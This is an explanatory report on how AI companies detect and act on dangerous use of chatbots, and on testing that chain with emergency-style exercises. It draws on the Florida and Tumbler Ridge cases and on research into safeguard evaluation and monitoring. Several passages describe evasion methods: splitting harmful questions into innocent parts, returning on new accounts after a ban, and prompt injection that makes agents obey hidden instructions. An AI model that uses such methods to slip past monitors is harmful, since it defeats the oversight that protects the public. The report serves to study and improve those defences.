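# Testing AI misuse response systems with exercise methods from emergency management

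## What is a misuse response system, and what would it mean to exercise one?

A misuse response system is the set of tools, staff, rules and outside contacts that an AI company uses to notice dangerous use of its AI and act on it. Software scans conversations for signs of misuse, reviewers read what it flags, and the company then warns the user, restricts or closes the account, or in rare cases reports the person to the police. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That figure can also include accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country.

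Emergency response also depends on passing information from one group to another. News of a flood or a chemical leak travels from callers to dispatchers to crews, hospitals and officials, and a plan that reads well can fail at any step. Emergency managers therefore run exercises, which are planned activities that test plans, procedures and abilities against an invented event. An exercise can be as small as a discussion around a table or as large as a real-time operation with actual crews. The same method could in principle test a misuse response system by staging an invented threat and observing what the company's tools and people do with it.

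### The path of one conversation

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he was going to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted down her hobbies and the places she often went, and he described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report for the South Korean outlet iNews24. He also claimed to have bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, detected the warning signs, reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed the information to investigators in Florida, and the police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

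OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the stages such a conversation can go through. It is the company's account of its own procedure, so it shows how cases are meant to be handled.

Automated tools first scan what users write and their account activity. These tools include classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known illegal material. The only decision at this stage is whether to flag a conversation or an account for a person to review. OpenAI's English-language policy page *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* also lists user reports as a source of cases. ChatGPT's refusal to answer is a separate safeguard. OpenAI trains the model to refuse help with violence, but it does not say that a refusal by itself sends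 the conversation to a reviewer.

In contextual human review, a trained reviewer receives the flag, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI limits how much user information reviewers can see. The reviewer may conclude that the user broke the rules or might commit violence, ask for a more detailed human review, dismiss the case or lower its priority. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority. A handoff is any point at which one tool, team or organisation passes a case to the next. The Florida case had at least three handoffs, when it passed from software to a reviewer, from OpenAI to the FBI, and from the FBI to local police.

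Only the limited subset of cases with signs of potentially serious real-world harm goes on to deeper investigation. Staff with more context and expertise then rate the overall risk against structured criteria, which OpenAI does not list. The company uses their assessment to help decide whether to involve anyone outside it.

Most account action never gets that far. When reviewers find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off the person's access immediately, close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones, and the matter usually stays between the company and the user. Milder measures include warnings and limits on access. In late October 2026 the company also announced that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI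 To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

A referral is a company's report of a user to the police or another outside authority. OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm ...", and that mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. The man in Florida had supplied a target, a method and a date. OpenAI calls its criteria flexible because many people will not supply such details. OpenAI's earlier *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said only that the company "may" refer a case of imminent threat. It also said that the company was not referring self-harm cases, for privacy reasons.

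Finally, a user who loses an account can appeal. OpenAI may reassess the case with any new information the user adds, and it reverses its action against the account if the appeal succeeds. But an appeal cannot undo what police have already done in response to a report.

Anthropic's process is broadly similar but puts more emphasis on intervening during the conversation. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, for example, the system can add instructions in real time that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. Anthropic responds to patterns of violations with warnings and account closures. That description doesn't mention the police, but Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks. Since July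 2026 the company's consumer privacy policy has allowed it to share conversations with police on its own "good faith belief", without a court order, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*.

Anthropic also reported 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026, or roughly one reversal for every nine or ten appeals. Such a system evidently produces wrongful bans regularly, so a test needs to look for them as well as for missed threats.

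### What companies do not disclose

Outsiders know the stages but few of the quantities that govern them, and thresholds are the clearest gap. Anthropic's older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, mentions "rules and thresholds that we continually refine" and a queue for human review but gives no numbers for either. Brinsa found no published threshold for the two police referrals. Companies have a decent reason for some of this secrecy, since anyone who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it.

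That reason is weaker for staffing. OpenAI has described its review team only as "small". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that "cannot keep up" with the material.

Review times are mostly private too, with two partial exceptions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company strives to complete human review in under one hour for Trusted Contact, a feature that lets an adult name someone whom ChatGPT may alert about a serious self-harm concern. That goal covers only one kind of alert, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often it meets it. The second exception is the moderation data that OpenAI must publish under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that a median time to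 act of "0 hours" means between one and thirty minutes, and that some category figures are medians of other medians, not weighted by the number of reports. Readers can't work out from such figures how long a threat of violence takes to get from the first flag to the police.

Counts of law enforcement referrals have only begun to appear. OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter, but it gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*) and no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Readers cannot tell whether 200 reflects caution or haste without knowing how many cases reviewers considered and turned down. More data may follow, because OpenAI plans a Community Safety Report for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*) and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons,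 ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act.

### Why the signs arrive in pieces

The Florida messages were blunt, but often the warning signs are clear only when messages are read together. An ordinary question about when a particular gym closes reads differently if the same person wrote a week earlier, in another chat, that a former partner who trains there deserves to suffer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that the later conversation may look benign to a system that has no record of the earlier one. To address this, a specialised model writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. These notes currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology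 and cyber safety later.

Some users scatter the signs of misuse on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that classifiers consisting of a language model with simple instructions are easy to evade if someone splits a malicious request into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over different accounts. Other users scatter the signs because they work in teams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one customer of OpenAI's programming interface, along with paid advertisements and the messaging service Telegram. Much of what the scammers asked for was office work, such as translation, accounting and help with a website.

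In another case from the same report, a person with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI would have passed a test that checked only whether the model refused.

Anthropic has a tool for the same difficulty, hierarchical summarisation, which condenses single interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries together to catch conduct that Anthropic says looks like a violation "only in aggregate". All these tools change what the reviewer sees. A reviewer with one message and no history may reasonably but wrongly dismiss the case. The natural test material is therefore a multi-turn scenario, a staged threat whose signs are spread over several messages, conversations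 or accounts.

### How an exercise differs from other tests

AI companies already test their safeguards in several ways, and readers could take "exercise" to mean any of them. Suppose a company wanted to know how it would handle another conversation like the one in Florida.

An AI company could run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule. OpenAI's evaluation of its own safety updates was close to this. The company took conversations that imitate high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, performance in harm-to-others cases improved by 52% when the case ran across several conversations and by 16% within single long conversations. These numbers are useful, though OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. The evaluation measured only the model's replies and did not test how a reviewer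 would have assessed the same conversations.

Or it could commission red teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard. They might coax the model into helping the stalker, or phrase his plans so that no classifier flags them. The Frontier Model Forum also describes exercises in which a red team attacks while a blue team defends and monitors, and these are the closest to emergency management exercises. But a red team aims to break something and will use any trick that works, while the designers of an emergency exercise want a plausible event that makes people carry out the plan, including routine steps such as finding the right telephone number. If the blue team were the company's actual reviewers, and the staged case went on to a mock referral, the two methods would be largely the same.

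An audit checks documents and controls. An auditor could establish that written referral criteria exist, that reviewers were trained in them, and that the logs record who approved each ban. These checks matter, and an exercise is a poor substitute for them. But the auditor would not learn whether a reviewer on a busy night would notice that a rambling conversation about a gym meets the criteria.

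In an exercise, the staged conversation would enter the system and the company's staff would respond under their usual procedures, while observers noted who did what, when, and with what information. An exercise would cover far fewer cases than a benchmark, which can run thousands of inputs and estimate an error rate. It might use one threat and a few harmless lookalikes, such as a novelist researching a murder, so it could show that a handoff failed but not how often it fails.

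### The right action, in time

An exercise would have to test whether the chain produces the right action in time. The man in Florida had set a deadline of the end of the month, so even a well-reasoned referral in April could have come too late. A fast response would also be a failure if it sent police to the novelist's home. Quickly banning the user can be the wrong action when the danger lies outside the chatbot, a concern that became acute after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

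Applying emergency exercises to this chain is still a proposal, with little direct evidence behind it. One outside test came close, though it covered only one way of reporting misuse. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened an account as an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's form for European users. They published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Like an exercise, the test used a staged user and the real procedure, but the researchers were outside the company and could not see where the reports stalled.

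At least one AI company already runs something like a tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss what they would do. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams talk through possible scenarios, according to a company spokesperson; Anthropic declined to comment. The industry planning Curi describes is mainly about the political aftermath of a catastrophe, particularly educating members of Congress. The spokesperson did not say whether any of OpenAI's scenarios starts with a user's messages and follows them to a decision about calling the police.

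## Why can each part work and the whole response still fail?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed six more people and herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, reviewers had examined it, and the company had banned it. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, each of these steps worked as intended. But the company did not tell the police about the account until after the attack.

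### What OpenAI admits

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. Solomon and other ministers had met OpenAI in Ottawa two days earlier. According to O'Leary, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI found a violation and shut the account down. Based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

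OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police but did not, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public. Its system for spotting people who return after a ban for violent activities had not caught her. The company gave the account to the police after finding it. O'Leary did not say when the shooter opened the account or what she wrote there, so it is unclear whether it held any new warning signs.

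O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun work "several months ago" on its more flexible referral criteria, which do not require a stated target, means and timing. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. Her wording suggests that the criteria changed before the attack, but OpenAI had not answered reporters' questions about the exact date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If so, then for some time before the attack OpenAI had criteria under which it would have referred the case, but apparently nobody had reread the closed file. O'Leary mentioned no review of earlier bans.

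In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked, and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. It would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated detection, keep working on the referral criteria with the Canadian government, and direct users in distress to local help. By late April, the company said it had created the contact channel (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town the same month for not alerting the police to the banned account.

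It is unknown whether a referral would have prevented the attack, though David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, believes the attack could have been prevented. The police had already answered several mental health calls about the shooter, and they had once seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. A referral in June 2025 would have given them one more piece of information seven or eight months before the attack, but nobody knows how they would have responded.

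### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March, alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack. paNOW's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reports that 37 suits had reached the federal court in northern California by early September, first seven from victims' families and then 30 from students and school staff. The province sued later that month, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

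The most serious allegation is that OpenAI overruled its own safety team's recommendations. The 30 September complaints attribute this to officials responsible for the company's public relations, according to MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia alleges that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders, including Altman, overruled it. No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

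OpenAI says the activity on the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which amounts to denying that it held back a case that qualified under its own rules. However, O'Leary wrote that "we" did not identify such planning, and "we" could mean reviewers, executives or both. Her statement could be true even if some staff wanted to call the police.

In court, OpenAI has relied mostly on arguments that don't depend on who decided what in June 2025. In September it asked for dismissal, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out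 Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed. The conversations should help outsiders judge whether the reviewers applied the criteria correctly. They will not settle the allegation that staff were overruled, for which the plaintiffs are seeking OpenAI's internal documents on the decision.

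### Five kinds of failure

The table sorts failures of a misuse response system into five kinds. This is a working classification and not an industry standard.

| Failure | Invented example | Tumbler Ridge, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signal | Software treats a week of messages about a former partner as ordinary complaints, and no reviewer sees them. | Software caught the first account but did not connect the second to the banned user. |
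| Wrong threshold | A classifier scores a conversation at 0.7, but reviewers see only those that score 0.8 or more. | OpenAI promised to reassess its automated thresholds. It did not say that any had been wrong. |
| Correct application of a poor rule | A reviewer decides against a referral because the user gave no date, as the guidance requires. | This fits the June 2025 decision best. |
| Lost handoff | A reviewer escalates a case to a colleague who went on leave that morning. | There is no sign of one. The account reached human review. |
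| Action that did not last | The company bans a user, who carries on with another account. | The shooter used a second account. |

A wrong threshold is easy to confuse with a poor rule, partly because OpenAI uses "threshold" for its whole test for referrals. In the table, a wrong threshold means that a step measures something relevant but sets the bar too high or too low, which a company can correct by collecting examples and moving the bar. A poor rule makes staff look for the wrong thing. OpenAI's earlier criteria seem to have relied heavily on whether users discussed a target, means and timing, since the company later made those details less important. A dangerous person may mention none of them, in which case changing how confident reviewers must be that the details are present would not help.

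If the plaintiffs are right that staff were overruled, none of the five kinds fits the June decision very well. The case and a recommendation to refer it would have reached people with the authority to decide, so no handoff would have failed. The rule might even have been adequate. The fault would lie in who could set a recommendation aside, and for what reasons.

### How four good stages make a weak chain

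A response can also fail often without a poor rule or any interference from executives. Take an invented threat that has to pass through four stages. The software flags the conversation with a probability of 0.90. If it does, the reviewer escalates the case with a probability of 0.80. If the case gets that far, specialists choose the right action with a probability of 0.85. And if they choose correctly, the company carries out the action in time, and it lasts, with a probability of 0.90. The chance that all four stages succeed is

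0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.5508,

or about 55%. Out of 1,000 such threats the software would miss 100, reviewers would wrongly dismiss 180, specialists would choose the wrong action in 108, and the action would come too late or fail to last in another 61. The head of every stage could report success in at least four cases out of five, while the company dealt properly with little more than half of the threats.

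Improving the weakest stage helps, but the whole chain can still fail often. If reviewers escalated 90% of the flagged threats instead of 80%, the chain would succeed 62% of the time. Four equally reliable stages would each have to succeed about 97.4% of the time for the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time.

The multiplication works only because each probability after the first is conditional: it counts only the cases that passed every earlier stage. A company that tested its stages separately would usually have measured something else. Suppose that 80 of 100 threats are blunt and the other 20 are scattered over several chats. The software flags 90 threats, including all the blunt ones and 10 of the scattered ones. Reviewers then recognise 70 of the 80 blunt threats and 2 of the 10 scattered ones. That is 72 of the 90 flagged threats, so the reviewers' conditional success rate is 80%.

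If the company had tested the reviewers alone on blunt threats, they would have scored 87.5%. Multiplying that by the software's 90% predicts that 79 threats would make it through both stages, which is too many. If the test had used all 100 threats, the reviewers would have scored 74%, and the prediction would be 67, which is too few. Neither test gave the reviewers the mixture of cases that the software would have sent them. Reviewers who know they are being tested and have no queue waiting may also do better than they would on a busy night.

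### When failures have the same cause

In this example, both the software and the reviewers struggle with the scattered threats. That overlap makes the chain do better than the lower prediction, because many of the threats that reviewers would have missed never reach them. Overlap does harm when one check is supposed to back up another. If two reviewers each miss 20% of threats and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same threat only 4% of the time. If both err because of the same sentence in their guidance, they could jointly miss the full 20%.

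Such common causes could also arise in a misuse response system. If the software attaches only the latest chat to a case, the reviewer and the specialist will both judge the case without the earlier chats. If a company writes the same definition of an imminent threat into its classifier's instructions and its staff guidance, the software and the staff will tend to overlook the same people. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the June 2025 account. Involving that many people offers little protection against a poor rule if they all have to follow it.

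The calculation also assumes that the company has only one chance to catch each threat, but real users often return to a subject. With three independent chances at 55%, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. But assuming independence is optimistic. Suppose the overall success rate on the first attempt is still 55%, but the company's rules never recognise 30% of threats. Three attempts then catch only about 69% of all threats, and no number of attempts can catch more than 70%.

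A ban affects how many more chances the company has to identify a dangerous user. It removes one source of help for the user, but the company also stops seeing what the user is thinking about, unless staff can recognise the same person on a new account. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account may have offered another such chance. Extra chances also make the company more likely to flag someone harmless, and any fair score has to include those false alarms.

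### How delays add up

Teams in a chain can make every decision correctly and still finish too late. Suppose each of four teams handles 80% of its cases in one hour, but takes 48 hours over the rest because they arrive at the weekend or need a lawyer. Each team's median time is one hour, so someone who adds up the medians will expect the whole response to take four hours. But if the delays are independent, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases avoid them all. The other 59% take at least 51 hours, which makes the median for the whole response 51 hours. If the user has threatened to act tomorrow night, the response will usually be too late.

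Slow handling would matter in a case like the one in Florida, where the man had set himself a deadline. It does not seem to have been the problem in Tumbler Ridge, where months passed between the ban and the attack.

### What an exercise could have exposed

What an exercise would have found at OpenAI in 2025 is conjecture, but some of these failures are much easier to stage than others.

The second account is probably the best candidate for an exercise. The people running it could play a user whom the company bans for violent content and who then returns on another account. They would watch whether anyone connected the two accounts, whether the second reviewer could see the file on the first, and whether the earlier ban affected the decision. One staged user could reveal that the second reviewer never gets the file, a fault that would affect every such case.

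Exercises are also a good way to test handoffs, especially those that real cases seldom reach. The June 2025 case stopped before anyone had to contact the Canadian police, so it would not have revealed any weakness in that contact. In an exercise, the organisers can make the staged threat explicit enough to justify a referral, then see whether staff know which police force to call and what they are allowed to send. They can also time the process to see how long it takes and where the case is delayed.

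A benchmark is usually the right way to test for missed signals and wrong thresholds, because choosing a classifier's cutoff requires many cases, both dangerous and harmless.

An exercise might well have missed the failure that seems to have mattered most. Suppose OpenAI had run one in the spring of 2025 with a staged user who wrote about violence for days without giving a target, a method or a date. The reviewers would have banned the account, found that the case didn't meet the referral criteria, and recorded their reasons. Observers judging these actions by the company's own rules would have had to mark them all correct.

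In a discussion afterwards, a police officer or psychiatrist might have objected that people who intend violence don't always announce the details. But OpenAI would still have had to decide how much privacy to give up, and how many harmless people to report, to catch one more dangerous person. An exercise can show managers what their rule does in a particular case, but they still have to decide whether to accept the result.

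O'Leary's claim that OpenAI would refer the account today is easier to test. She made it knowing what the user had gone on to do, and that knowledge tends to make earlier signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI could change the identifying details in the June 2025 conversations, mix them with similar but harmless cases, and give them all to reviewers who do not know the case. If the reviewers referred the shooter's account but few of the others, the claim would be much more convincing. The test would have to take place before the conversations become widely known.

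The alleged overruling of staff would be hard to reproduce in an exercise. Executives would have to take part, and they would know that an invented case could not lead to headlines. An exercise could more realistically check who has the power to reject a safety team's recommendation and whether that person has to write down a reason.

After the February letter, Eby said that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a national minimum. Global News noted that Canada's privacy law did not then require private companies to report illegal or troubling behaviour to the police. A legal minimum could be badly drawn, but it would let observers compare a company's decisions with something other than its own criteria.

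## What do current tests of misuse safeguards leave untested?

Public tests of how the AI industry deals with misuse are usually either technical tests or tabletop exercises. In technical tests, researchers feed dangerous material to a model or filter and count what gets through. In tabletop exercises, officials and company staff discuss how they would handle an invented crisis. The technical tests have become fairly good at measuring whether software detects a threat, but they reveal much less about how people respond after that.

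### What counts as evidence that a safeguard works

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out a five-step procedure. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and their safeguards before and after release.

A developer first turns its policies into requirements. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer then lists its safeguards. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. Next, it gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough, such as results from red teaming or existing sets of test prompts, and asks outsiders to produce or check some of that evidence. It also plans regular retests, because people keep finding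 new ways around safeguards. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirements. The institute would like developers to show that reasoning to outside reviewers and possibly publish a redacted version.

This procedure suits safeguards that withhold help. The institute defines misuse safeguards as "technical interventions", and its sample requirement is about prevention. A developer could meet such a requirement even if its reviewers failed to recognise someone like the man in Florida, who was dangerous because of what he meant to do, not because of anything ChatGPT might teach him. The five steps allow a requirement such as "a reviewer must see any explicit threat to a named person within an hour", but a developer would have to think of it, and red teaming the model would not show whether the company met it.

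### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical company whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count only attempts that take more than two weeks.

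The company first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays a red team to try to get the model to answer them, and records how much time each member spends and how many requests succeed. It grades the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. The company uses these records to estimate how much extra time a real attacker would need because of the safeguards.

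An "uplift model" converts the extra time into risk. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The red team's results change p(t). Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant makes Q requests a day, and so needs r/Q days for r requests. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the chance of success that the novice would have had after r/Q days now arrives only after r/Q + E(r) days. Some novices will have given up by then. The uplift is the harm expected with the guarded assistant minus the harm expected if the assistant did not exist.

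As an invented example, suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, and half give up after 30 days and half after 90. If their chances of success with an unguarded assistant are 2% and 10%, the company would expect 1.2 successes a year. Now suppose safeguards double the time every task takes. The novices then complete only 15 or 45 days' worth of work, their chances fall to, say, zero and 4%, and the expected number of successes falls to 0.4. If 0.2 successes a year would have occurred without any AI, the guarded assistant adds 0.2 and the unguarded one adds 1.0. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but a company that uses it must at least state what its red-team results mean for the public.

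Bans need a separate test because repeatedly closing the red team's accounts would leave its members less time to look for weaknesses and make the results erratic. The company therefore tells them when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds time to their score. Another red team determines how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer tests the parts and combines the results.

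Human review plays a much smaller part in the argument. Under the hypothetical company's plan, a person reviews the most serious incidents and reports the user to the authorities. The red-team tests do not measure whether that person recognises the danger or knows whom to call. The uplift model also leaves this out, because it assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

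This omission makes the safety argument more cautious, since a police report that stopped an attacker would push the real risk below the estimate. But the calculation does not measure whether a company's reviewers do their job. The adjustment for bans also assumes that the company would have issued them, which is reasonable if software closes the accounts but less reasonable if someone has to approve each closure.

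The safety case also relies on a claim that the company will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of identifying the risk. In a simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to exceed the company's limit after a way of defeating all the safeguards became available, so a month would be soon enough. Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary and that some kinds of harm would come much faster. The safety case's only evidence that the company will act within a month is the company's policy of doing so. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers run "drills" to practise their response before release. Emergency managers use that word for an exercise that tests a single function, and such a drill would directly test whether the company can act within a month.

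### How well software spots misuse

There is far more data on detection. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared specialised filters with general language models on a benchmark called BELLS. They collected 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 prompts in forms meant to get past safeguards. Each system judged one prompt at a time. The general models received only a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign.

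GPT-4 did best. It caught about 87% of the harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. The best specialised system was Nvidia's NeMo, which itself ran on GPT-3.5. It caught 86% of the plain harmful prompts and 80% of the disguised ones, but it also flagged 19% of the harmless prompts. Another product, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the disguised prompts and almost none of the plain ones, apparently because it recognised the form of known tricks and not the harmful content. (The summary table in the paper seems to have the labels for plain and disguised prompts the wrong way round, judging by the separate breakdown by type of harm.)

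The benchmark combines these rates into one score. Half of the score depends on not flagging harmless prompts, a quarter on flagging plain harmful prompts, and a quarter on flagging disguised ones. A filter that flagged nothing would therefore score 0.5, as would one that flagged everything. GPT-4 scored 0.93, and the weakest specialised system scored 0.65.

Mariaccia and colleagues tested these systems in early 2025 and could not test the monitors that AI companies use internally, so the ranking is weak evidence of what protects users today. They also found that models often answered prompts that the same models, when asked, classified as harmful. This happened up to 30% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half the time with Mistral Large. Counting refusals can therefore be a poor measure of what a model would detect.

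BELLS contains only single prompts, so it cannot test how safeguards respond when the signs of misuse are spread across several prompts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied that problem in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using a method called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. Stateful defences remember a user's earlier messages. The researchers needed questions that weak models could not answer and safety-trained models would refuse, because otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split the question up. They also needed evidence that a strong model could answer the questions if it did not refuse. Of the 4,800 candidates they generated, only 50 biology questions passed all the filters, along with some cybersecurity questions.

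When the researchers asked GPT-5 the biology questions directly, it answered about 1% of them correctly. They got the right answer to about 51% by splitting the questions into innocent-looking parts.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The harmless items came from questions on similar subjects that the models would answer, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising the topic. A classifier the researchers trained for this task scored 0.89 on ordinary attempts to trick a model, but only 0.76 on the pieces of split-up questions.

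Brown and colleagues then had software keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages and judge the user from that record. This raised a larger general model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained classifier's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Users who adapted to the defence could still cause many more false alarms.

The study's "users" were random samples of 10 to 400 messages, so none of them did anything outside the test or came back after a ban. The method also assumes that a company can trace all the messages to one person, which OpenAI could not do with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's two accounts. Finally, the study assumes that when the software decides a user is harmful, the company blocks all further requests without anyone reviewing the decision.

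### Why the moment of a flag matters

In October 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) added a test of when a monitor raises the alarm. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful task into steps that look harmless. In others, the agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads (prompt injection). The benchmark also includes harmless tasks and refusals by the agent.

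Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords from the replies, and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late because nobody can recall the data.

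Counting only first flags that fall inside the window changes the results a great deal. The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups and let each wrongly flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts. On split-up tasks, one monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation flagged 96% of the harmful transcripts but put its first flag inside the window in only 17% of them. A monitor that saw the same conversation but judged the agent's latest action flagged 94% and put its first flag inside the window in 43%. No monitor did so in more than 50%. Prompt injection was easier for the monitor that judged actions, which flagged 95% of those transcripts inside the window. On the same transcripts, the monitor that judged content did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.52.

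These percentages are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold using the same transcripts they scored. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the share inside the window on split-up tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average for their main model. The edges of the window are also uncertain. AI raters decided where it opened, and two different models picked the same message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts they both labelled.

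Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was taking preparatory steps. For a human reviewer, an early flag can be almost as bad as no flag. A reviewer who opens the example at message 14 will find a draft email and may reasonably dismiss the case. If that dismissal also lowers the priority of later flags on the account, the company may give the account less attention when the real evidence appears.

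The right moment to flag an agent depends on what the company will do in response. Pramod and colleagues assume that a flag stops the agent, which justifies a strict standard. A flag that comes too early to warrant stopping the agent could still be useful if it only led someone to check again in an hour.

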